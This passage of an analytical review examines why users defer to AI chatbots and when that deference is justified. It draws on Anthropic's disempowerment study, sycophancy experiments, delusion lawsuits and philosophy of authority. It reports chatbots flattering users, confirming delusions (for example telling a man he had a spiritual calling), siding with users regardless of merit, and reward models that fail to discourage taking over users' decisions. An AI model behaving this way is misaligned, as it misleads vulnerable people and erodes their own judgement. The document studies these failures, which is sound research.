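Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes Claude confirming a delusion or supplying invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also searched for remarks suggesting that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of the belief, and most still held it. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then expressed regret with remarks like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of a user later disowning a moral judgement taken from Claude.

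The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. They also analysed each conversation separately, so someone who took advice in one chat and complained about it in another could go uncounted. However, false alarms would make the rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the analysis.

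Personal conversations carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, although a chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure for relationships nearer 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all of a general chatbot's traffic will therefore greatly understate the risk in personal conversations.

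Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm became more common as authority projection increased. Of the four conditions, authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations with actual harm. Statements like "you know better than me" are therefore a useful warning sign, but the association doesn't show that seeing Claude as an authority caused the harm. The same model rated authority projection and harm from the same text, and a long conversation gives both more chances to appear. People who write openly about their devotion may also write more openly about their regrets.

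### Why users approved of risky conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that, on each of the three scales, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

One explanation is sycophancy, since people like being told they are right. Some may also be glad to have the decision made for them. Others may have got good advice, since the scales measure only the potential for harm. A person who wanted help with a difficult message has reason to be pleased when she gets it. The ratings can't separate these explanations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them, and most users never rate anything.

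Training a model to earn more thumbs up could reward these conversations. Anthropic uses models to predict which replies people prefer, and the researchers tested one of them on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to take over. The model neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged the risky replies.

Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted on advice, or adopted a moral judgement, against their own values. This is close to true by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, so developers can't rely on complaints to find them.

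The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause. Anthropic had recently released new models, but the rise took several months, and the people leaving feedback may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about those mistakes, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

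### Logs from other chatbots

Anthropic's figures cover one product, and the company defined the categories and used its own model to judge its own model. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. But the researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own logs, though none appears to have published a comparable count.

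Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often users questioned answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which is the opposite of deferring to them. Users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to an answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

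People did not necessarily defer 71% of the time, because a user who carries on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, known it already or privately dismissed it. The logs also don't show whether the answers that people challenged were wrong. The true rate of deference probably lies between the tiny share of users who say the AI knows best and the large majority who raise no objection, and logs alone can't narrow that range much.

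About 32% of the answers appealed to authority by mentioning research, experts or some other outside source, but only 1.3% included a web address that the user could open. Users tended to check and challenge more when answers included these appeals.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes asking an AI from delegating to it, which means basing an important decision on its answer with little checking, comparison or thought. The article concludes that existing studies do not yet show that such delegation is widespread.

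To learn which signs in a log indicate deference, researchers need conversations whose outcomes they also know. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links people's behaviour while using a chatbot to a measurement of their over-reliance, and identifies five patterns of behaviour associated with it. An assessor could look for such patterns in real logs, though people may behave differently when the decision is their own.

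### When a chatbot confirms a spiritual mission

Individual cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how common it is. Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, reports a Californian man's lawsuit against OpenAI. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on reporting by Ars Technica. It says that he has bipolar disorder and isn't religious outside manic episodes. During one episode, he told ChatGPT about an argument with a plane's crew. He alleges that it described the incident as a spiritual experience and a special calling, and kept developing the idea after he wrote that he was afraid he was delusional. He came to believe that he was Jesus, and later that ChatGPT was Jesus or God and would soon appear to him. He survived a suicide attempt. In some of the conversations, ChatGPT did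 advise him to get professional help.

*You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a similar lawsuit about an Alabama woman who died by suicide. The claims in both lawsuits are allegations, not findings.

In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the *Rolling Stone* reporter Miles Klee relays a woman's account of her husband's disappearance. Through conversations with ChatGPT, he became convinced that a storm heading for their part of Missouri was an apocalyptic event and that he had to save people from it. He drove into the storm, and searchers later found his car but not him. Klee says that people in such cases often believe chatbots to be "objectively correct and authoritative".

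Clinical reports give more medical detail, but they show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI, but drugs had also played a part in his psychosis. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". He already believed this before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, when he was spending only a few hours on games and social media.

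Moore and colleagues collected the full chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. One participant tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. But many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often such messages are harmless.

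In many of these cases the user supplied the belief and the chatbot agreed, which looks more like the man who had already decided to apologise to his brother than like deference. But a person who asks ChatGPT whether he is delusional, and stops worrying because it says he isn't, is deferring on the question that matters most. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in a cluster about cosmic identities, where users treated each confirmation from Claude as independent evidence. Assessors should therefore look for the moment when a user expresses doubt and record what the chatbot says next.

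*DelusionEval* (2026) took conversations from 18 people who had been through such spirals and tested how current chatbots would continue them. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals.

### Searching the logs of the three test systems

Suppose the general assistant has 2 million conversations in a week, and a model flags 800 in which the user says that the assistant's judgement is better than her own. With users' permission, reviewers read all 800 and confirm 500. They also read a random 5,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one more case. Each conversation in this sample represents about 400 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the model missed 400 cases. But finding one case is consistent with the model having missed anywhere from about 10 to 2,200, so the true total could be anywhere from about 510 to 2,700. Reviewers could narrow this range by reading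 more conversations about relationships, health and religion, where such statements are probably more common.

The authority projection scale would be nearly useless for a chatbot presented as a god. Worshippers will naturally call it "Lord" and ask for its blessing, so almost every sincere user would be rated as a severe case. Assessors should instead look for reports of action, such as a widow writing that she has put her house up for sale because the god told her to. They should also check whether she mentions having discussed the sale with anyone else.

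Logs usually lack the user's first answer, but the doctor app's logs sometimes include it because some users state a plan before they get advice ("I was about to go to the emergency room"). In a hypothetical case, 200 such users planned to see a doctor, the app told them all to wait, and a panel of doctors later judged that 20 of them should have gone. If 14 of those 20 replied that they would wait, the app talked 70% of them out of care they needed. Many other users will leave without saying what they decided, so the figure covers only those who replied. The app's maker should also contact the 14 at once.

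## Finding out why users defer

A widow might put her house up for sale because a chatbot presented as a god advised it. She might have followed the advice because a god seemed to be speaking, because the answer sounded certain, because it matched what she already wanted, or because she was tired of deciding. Giving the app a plainer name would help only in the first case. Asking her may not reveal the reason, since people are poor judges of what influenced them. An assessor has to change one possible cause at a time and see whether deference falls.

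### Cues about the source and the content of the message

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two routes to persuasion. People think about the arguments on the central route, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues that take less effort to judge, such as the speaker's expertise. Landes and colleagues link the central route to attending to reasons and the peripheral route to deference.

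An assessor can find out which route users take by varying the adviser's name and the quality of its reasons separately. In the experiments on moral advice, neither changing the name nor removing the reasons made a significant difference, which doesn't fit either route neatly. The "seems good enough" rule that Landes and colleagues propose would explain this, because users following it treat sensible-looking text as a cue in itself. They also suspect that opinions changed this way may soon change back. An assessor could check by asking users the same question a month later.

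The message seems to matter more on factual questions. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations with an AI adviser were much more persuasive than one-line hints that gave only the AI's answer. People who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting, roughly as the two-route theory predicts. But a conversation can contain flattery as well as arguments, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so the arguments may not be what persuaded people.

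The evidence that source cues cause deference is therefore weak so far, though researchers don't seem to have tested a cue as strong as a god's name.

### The belief that machines are neutral

Many people assume that machines are precise and free of human bias, an assumption psychologists call the "machine heuristic". Someone who assumes this may treat a chatbot's opinion of her marriage as an impartial judgment. She would probably give the same words less weight if she thought a person had written them.

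People describe even very partial chatbots as neutral. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat some users' actions as justified and others' as unjustified. The two groups called it "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

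One reason users defer may be that chatbots flatter them in academic language. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, so Stanford University's suggestion that users can't tell when an AI is being too agreeable probably goes too far. Users may notice that a chatbot agrees with them without considering this a form of bias.

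It is less clear whether believing that an AI is neutral makes people follow its advice. On questions about science and logic, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The machine heuristic predicts such an advantage on factual questions. However, the advisers wrote their own messages, so the AI may have argued better. A fairer test would show participants the same messages, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human.

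### Attribution of a mind

Users might also defer to a chatbot because it seems to have a mind. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026) describes a theory that language and turn-taking are enough to make people respond to a computer socially, even when they know it is a machine. *The Embodied Hijack* reviews research in which users attributed beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none.

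Believing that a chatbot can think affects deference differently from believing that it can feel. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, such as planning and guilt. Participants also answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

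Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. Those who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to follow its advice. These are only correlations, and about half the participants did the advice task before rating ChatGPT's mind, so the advice may have affected their ratings.

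Feelings may matter more for personal questions than for questions about populations. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that users trusted a model more when it seemed warm and seemed to understand their state of mind. These effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationships. But the study measured trust with ratings, which have been a poor guide to what people do.

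Oleksa's bachelor's thesis measured behaviour, using 108 participants and four moral dilemmas. Participants gave a warm chatbot's advice no more weight than a neutral one's. However, they hardly noticed the difference in tone, so the experiment is weak evidence about warmth that users do notice. In an exploratory analysis, participants who started out unsure followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. An assessor could test this by varying the chatbot's warmth and recording how sure each user was beforehand.

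### Displayed reasoning

Many newer models show users reasoning steps before the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" make a model look like a thinker, which makes deference possible but isn't enough to cause it. Few people would let a random stranger calculate a drug dose, even though they know the stranger can think. Users defer when the apparent thinker also seems to know more than they do. The steps can mislead users because they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

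The paper proposes a theory and reports no new data. Its evidence comes mostly from studies of other kinds of AI explanation. In one of them, some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Colombatto and colleagues found a link between perceived intelligence and advice-taking, which also fits the theory. The experiments on moral advice count against it because adding reasons didn't make the advice more influential, although a short argument differs from a display of reasoning.

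A direct test would be to give two groups of users the same answers, some of them wrong, and show the reasoning steps to only one group. If Lack and colleagues are right, the users who see the reasoning will follow more of the wrong answers and be more inclined to think the model knows better than they do.

### Fluent, confident wording

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. This works fairly well with a friend who hesitates when she is unsure, but a chatbot may sound just as certain when it is wrong as when it is right.

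In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

In one of the five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. In a third, paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little. The number of questions on which they consulted the AI fell from 5.3 out of six to 4.5, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%.

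This is strong evidence that people stop admitting ignorance when a machine offers them an answer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the experiments didn't compare confident answers with hesitant ones. An assessor could make that comparison by giving users the same wrong answer with and without an expression of doubt.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot can repeat a user's opinion back to her as if an authority had endorsed it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that this can mislead even someone with no bias towards her own views if she mistakes the chatbot's agreement for new evidence.

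Suppose a woman thinks it 60% likely that her sister insulted her on purpose. A friend who is right about such things 80% of the time hears the story and independently agrees. The woman should now be 86% sure:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

If a second, equally reliable friend also agrees independently, she should be 96% sure. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with whatever she says is not evidence, so she should stay 60% sure. But if she thinks the chatbot judges as well and as independently as her friends, she will also be 96% sure after it agrees twice.

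Weight on advice can't detect this effect, because the advice matches her first answer. An assessor needs to record users' confidence before and after the conversation. The assessor can also give the chatbot each sister's side of the story in turn and see whether it tells both they are right.

Commercial chatbots have often failed tests of this kind. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In the experiment with real conflicts, people whose chatbot defended them rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot criticised them. They were also less willing to make amends and trusted the chatbot more. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from approval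 and how much from criticism.

Sycophancy may also stop people from checking an answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance to win £97 and had them choose how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the person's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The more participants thought their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found the adviser.

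When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. It had apparently adapted to the people it was advising. The three groups' final donations did not differ significantly, which is not surprising if the model mostly approved of what people already planned to do.

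### Relief from a hard choice

A moral dilemma is distressing because it forces a choice between two bad options. Krügel and colleagues think people follow a chatbot's moral advice because any advice offers an easy way out. They infer this from their footbridge experiment, in which neither the adviser's name nor the argument made a significant difference.

The explanation is plausible, but the study reached it by elimination and did not measure distress or relief. Anchoring, or reasons that participants came up with themselves, could have produced the same results. Survey participants may also feel very little distress about an imaginary stranger on a bridge.

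To test for relief, an assessor could ask users how burdened they feel before and after the advice. If relief is the main cause of deference, the most burdened users should follow the advice most and feel better afterwards, even when it comes without reasons. A coin toss should also work nearly as well as the assistant. The film experiments show that relief can't be the only cause, because participants could avoid choosing without penalty by saying "I don't know", and they almost stopped doing so when they had the AI. But film questions are hardly a burden, so relief could still matter for moral ones.

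### Social causes

Reddit users in the study by Huang and colleagues liked chatbots because they were always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and didn't create the obligations that come with confiding in a friend. These qualities better explain why people ask chatbots for advice than why they accept the answers. In the surveys by Zheng and colleagues, religious people asked more often, but fear of being judged did not help to explain why. Easy access can still increase deference indirectly, because someone who asks only the chatbot never hears a second opinion.

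Some users may defer to an AI because they have no good human adviser or distrust the ones they have. Huang and colleagues cite early studies suggesting that people take religious questions to AI particularly where religious authorities are distant, contested or unavailable. An assessor could offer a random half of an app's users the chance to talk soon with a suitable person. If scarcity is the cause, these users should put less weight on the app's advice than the other half do. If most of them decline the offer, convenience or distrust is a likelier explanation.

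Users may also defer to a chatbot because an institution they respect, such as a church or hospital, has put its name on it. The evidence for this is thin, and the health workers in Rajasthan checked advice more carefully when it came in an official voice. An assessor could test the idea by showing the institution's name to some users and hiding it from others. If the endorsement affects deference, the effect should be largest among people who already trust the institution.

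A community can also teach its members to see a chatbot's output as special. Huang and colleagues found that replies on Reddit could legitimise a person's reliance on AI or challenge it. Their study is qualitative, so it can't show how much such replies change what people do. An assessor could measure this by showing new users the same chatbot answer with admiring comments, sceptical comments or none.

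### Where the explanations predict different things

A good first test is to give the system a plain name while keeping its words the same. If users defer because a god seems to be speaking, the words should have much less influence under the new name, whereas the name should hardly matter if users mainly want somebody to decide for them.

If users still defer after the AI's title changes, the cause could be relief, but it could also be sycophancy or confident wording. A fall in deference doesn't rule out relief, because some users may want an adviser who can take the blame, and an AI presented as a god can take more of it than one presented as an assistant. So each explanation also needs its own test.

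| Explanation | Expected effect of a plainer title | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Source cues | Large fall in deference | Vary the name, picture and voice separately |
| Belief in neutrality | Little change if users still know it is an AI | Attribute the same words to an AI and a person |
| Attribution of a mind | Some fall if the title suggests intelligence | Vary how intelligent and how warm the system seems |
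| Displayed reasoning | Little change | Hide the steps and keep the answer |
| Confident wording | Little change | Add honest expressions of doubt |
| Sycophancy | Little change | Hide the user's opinion from the model |
| Relief | Little change, unless users want someone to blame | Compare the advice with a coin toss |
| Lack of human advisers | Little change | Offer a prompt conversation with a person |

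### Diagnosing the three test systems

The likeliest causes differ between the three systems, so an assessor should start with a different test for each.

| System | Likeliest causes | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Deity chatbot | The god's name and voice; loneliness after a death | Give the same replies under a plain name |
| General assistant | Sycophancy; relief from a hard choice | Hide the user's opinion, then compare the advice with a coin toss |
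| Doctor app | The title; confident wording; no doctor available | Vary the title and the wording together |

Varying two features in the same experiment shows which one matters more. Suppose, as an invented example, that the doctor app wrongly tells four groups of users to stay at home. When the wording is confident, 80% follow the advice if the app has the doctor title and 76% if it has a plain one. When the app admits that it is unsure, 55% follow the advice with the doctor title and 50% with the plain one. The title adds only four or five points and the confident wording adds about 25, so renaming the app would reduce deference only slightly.

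## Judging whether the deference is justified

Deference is often reasonable. Patients, for example, don't have time to check the chemistry of every prescription before starting treatment. Deference to an AI system is unjustified when the system isn't reliable enough to support it, or when users have good reason to exercise their own judgement instead. Philosophers have developed standards for both cases, mostly with human advisers in mind. Religious traditions have their own rules about who may speak for them.

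### When an expert's word should replace your own reasoning

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority gives people reasons that replace their own. Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, who weighs both sides' reasons and makes a ruling. A neighbour who treats the ruling as one more consideration has missed the point of going to him. For Raz, an authority is justified if following it helps people act in line with the reasons that apply to them better than deciding for themselves would.

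Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. Baril's review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" and isn't simply added to them. This replacement, called preemption, is justified when a person conscientiously judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an authority doesn't need a mind.

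A good track record can make preemption attractive. Suppose a user of the doctor app is right 60% of the time about whether she needs a doctor, the app is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 42% of all cases, with the app right in 36% and the user right in 6%. If her hunches about when the app is wrong are no better than chance, she will lose six right answers for every one she gains by overriding it.

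Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI. Users may assume that a highly accurate system has already considered everything they know. An opaque system may also give them no reasons to replace the ones they gave up. Lange would count its output as one reason among others, and would have users withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
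- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. In practice, Lange's view is closer to preemption than it sounds, because both tell her to follow a reliable system when nothing seems wrong, though Lange's requires her to keep checking.

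The user's own knowledge matters most for the doctor app. In the Oxford-led trial of medical chatbots, many users left out facts that the model needed. A 90% success rate on complete case descriptions therefore doesn't apply to a woman who forgot to mention her blood thinners. She should tell the app about them and ask again before she relies on its answer.

Preemption can also take away understanding that people already have. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger objects that it gives problematic results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. A nurse who knows why antibiotics don't cure colds would gain nothing by coming to believe it only because an app gives the same answer.

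Lange also discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because they give up the beliefs they would need to recognise a bad leader. Some Krishna chatbots have said that killing is acceptable if it is one's duty. A user's conviction that murder is wrong is her best evidence against such a chatbot, but preemption seems to require her to set it aside. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of preemption that still allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, which should surely include a command to kill.

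### Choosing an expert without being one

A user also has to identify a reliable authority. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato, who has Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, does better than the vast majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. A lay person can look for evidence of this in an expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots pose a new problem for our usual ways of deciding what to believe, and applying each of Goldman's tests to them supports this to some extent.

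Lay people often can't follow an expert's argument, but they can watch how well the expert handles objections. This is poor evidence with a chatbot, which can reply instantly and fluently even when it is wrong. A chatbot's politeness isn't much better evidence. Alnasser and colleagues found that models apologised in 33% of their replies to objections, but kept their original claim in 59% of those apologetic replies.

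**Agreement.** Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a thousand such followers is no more evidence than the guru's word alone. For the same reason, agreement among copies of one model is not independent confirmation, and a user may not know that two apps with different names run on the same model.

Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and they agree on a question about which the user has no opinion. If their errors are independent, the shared answer has a 94% chance of being right. If the second system always repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. If it repeats the first half the time and answers independently the other half, the chance is 86%. Models from different companies may fall in between, because they learn from overlapping text.

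David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't always true. It could fail, for example, when followers have chosen their leader well. If a heart surgeon takes her own father to a particular colleague, her choice is evidence that the colleague is good. Agreement from a second copy of a model doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because the copy didn't choose whom to follow.

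**Credentials.** A medical licence shows that examiners have tested a doctor, and a regulator can take it away. An app can call itself a doctor without either safeguard. The nearest equivalent for an app is an independent test of the current version on the task it will perform, repeated after every major update. Exam results alone are not enough, because knowing a subject doesn't guarantee good advice. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which people advised by the top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers.

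**Interests.** A chatbot's maker needs money, even though the chatbot doesn't. According to AP's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, one AI Jesus costs $49.99 for 45 minutes a month. A company that charges by the minute earns more when conversations last longer, whether or not they help the user.

**Track record** is usually the best evidence, and lay people can sometimes check it themselves. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. But users of the doctor app will rarely find out when it was wrong, so its maker should publish how often the current version wrongly tells people to wait.

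### Can software be an authority at all?

On the usual view, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice. Rico Hauswald begins with the problem that AI seems to lack beliefs and so can't know anything. Yet people's relationships with AI systems resemble their relationships with experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes three possible solutions that Hauswald sees. We can deny that AI is an authority, accept that it has beliefs, or change the definition of authority.

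Hauswald redefines deference functionally. On his account, deferring to an AI system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest. Such deference is justified only if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, replies that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Bell prefers to keep the ordinary definition and reason about AI as if it were a human witness, except where the differences matter. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, also deny that AI can have genuine expertise, but they allow it "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

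Bell's objection is a good reason not to call every reliable object an authority. But it doesn't show that a user is wrong to believe a reliable system, just as a forester isn't wrong to judge a tree's age by its rings. The assessor can test the system's reliability without deciding whether it counts as an authority.

Responsibility is a more practical difference. Mizrahi argues that language models don't deserve the respect we give to authorities if they can't answer for what they tell people. Koskinen similarly argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that we can rely on AI but can't trust it in the full sense, because trust requires an agent who can take responsibility. A patient harmed by an app's bad advice needs someone to answer for it. The app's maker can do that, so an assessor should check who has agreed to investigate and correct errors.

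### Does indifference to truth rule out deference?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for its truth. Landes and colleagues apply this idea to language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in language. They conclude that deferring to a model's moral advice is particularly inappropriate.

An AI system, like a thermometer, can be reliable without caring about the truth. If tests show that a doctor app catches 98% of emergencies, its indifference to the truth is no reason to lower that figure. Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging models by the quality of their outputs instead of by Frankfurt's standard. Fisher's *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) argues that models can produce statements without first assessing whether they are true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this.

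When an app's reliability is unknown, it still matters whether it answers without regard to truth. To check this, an assessor should ask it questions outside its competence and count how often it declines to answer.

It also matters whether the user can check the answer herself. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes 2025) gives the example of someone who makes up an interpretation of Monet's haystack paintings. A listener can still look at the paintings and find that the interpretation is right, but has no similar way to check a friend's claim that he slept for three hours. A user can sometimes weigh a moral argument herself, as she could the interpretation of the paintings. She can't check a message supposedly from her dead husband that way, and nobody can question him as they could the friend.

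Deference to an AI system that is indifferent to truth can still be proper when there is good evidence that the system is reliable. Without such evidence, as with most moral and spiritual advice, that indifference removes one of the usual reasons for giving a speaker the benefit of the doubt.

### Deferring on moral questions

The philosopher Alison Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor who enjoys eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Even if the friend is right, Eleanor doesn't understand why. She can't explain the conclusion in her own words, or work out what it implies about leather shoes.

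The general assistant's users can end up in the same position. A woman who reports her colleague's false expenses because the assistant told her to may have done the right thing, but she will be no better prepared to decide what to do when another colleague takes home printer paper. Baril makes a related objection to Zagzebski, arguing that working out your own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well.

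David Enoch defends moral deference as a way to reduce the risk of doing wrong. He considers a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and change his mind later, while a friend tends to see the problem from the start. Enoch argues that when the next war begins, the man should adopt his friend's view. If he insists on his own judgement, he knowingly takes a greater risk of supporting an unjust war and harming other people, whose lives matter more than his moral education.

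This argument is strong when the adviser is more reliable, but the general assistant lacks the track record that Enoch's friend has. An assessor could try to build such a record for the assistant. Users would describe real dilemmas and what they planned to do, and the assistant would write advice that they don't see. A year later, the users would say what they now think they should have done. If the assistant's advice matched these later judgements much more often than the users' first plans did, that would be some evidence in its favour, though not proof, because people can also be wrong in hindsight.

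Consistency is easier to test. Scientific American describes a 2023 study in which models gave contradictory moral advice from one prompt to the next. If rewording a question reverses the advice without changing the facts, at least one answer is wrong.

Hills and Enoch can each be right about different decisions. If a user has to decide tonight whether to tell a friend's wife about a threat, the responsible choice may be to follow a proven adviser and think about the reasons tomorrow. A user who has a month to decide whether to become a vegetarian has little excuse for not thinking it through.

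In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a different kind of adviser, an "artificial moral advisor" that would ask a user about her values, gather the relevant facts and tell her which option fits those values best. If she cares most about her mother's independence, it might point out that a care home conflicts with this, or that she has overestimated the cost of help at home. She would defer to it about facts and consistency while keeping her own principles.

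This partly answers Hills, because the user already understands what she values. But the adviser would also help someone with cruel values be more consistently cruel. It would have to distinguish what a user values from what she wants to hear. If she seems tired, a good adviser would still remind her what she said about independence, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would tell her that the care home is fine.

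Landes and colleagues mention other proposals, including systems that would lead users through a Socratic dialogue. The Socratic systems fit Hills's standard best, because a system that only asks questions gives users no verdict to defer to.

### What religious authority rests on

Accurate knowledge of scripture is rarely enough for religious authority. Religion News Service notes that in Catholic teaching, only a priest can give sacramental absolution. The AI priest Father Justin could recite the right words, but on this view it couldn't absolve anyone, however good its software, because the power to absolve comes from ordination.

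Other traditions emphasise the link between teacher and student. Many Muslim scholars hold an *ijaza*, a teacher's permission to pass on a text or subject, often with a chain of earlier teachers behind it. Bharath explains that Hindu tradition regards a guru as necessary for *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth. Swami Sarvapriyananda, the monk who tried an AI trained on his lectures, compares a teacher to an oil lamp that lights another lamp. He thinks AI can help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality". A chatbot may not have a lineage to examine. AP reports that the makers of the $49.99 AI Jesus trained it on the King James Bible and sermons but haven't identified the preachers.

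Religious leaders also point to accountability and shared life. Kushal Pereira, a pastor in Sri Lanka, told Religion News Service that pastoring depends on relationships built through marriages, deaths and crises of faith. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor at a Catholic seminary in Minnesota, told Bharath that people who want to grow need a teacher who can disagree with them. Liz Bucar argues that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. If a chatbot misuses a verse in a private conversation, no congregation is there to confront it as it could confront a pastor.

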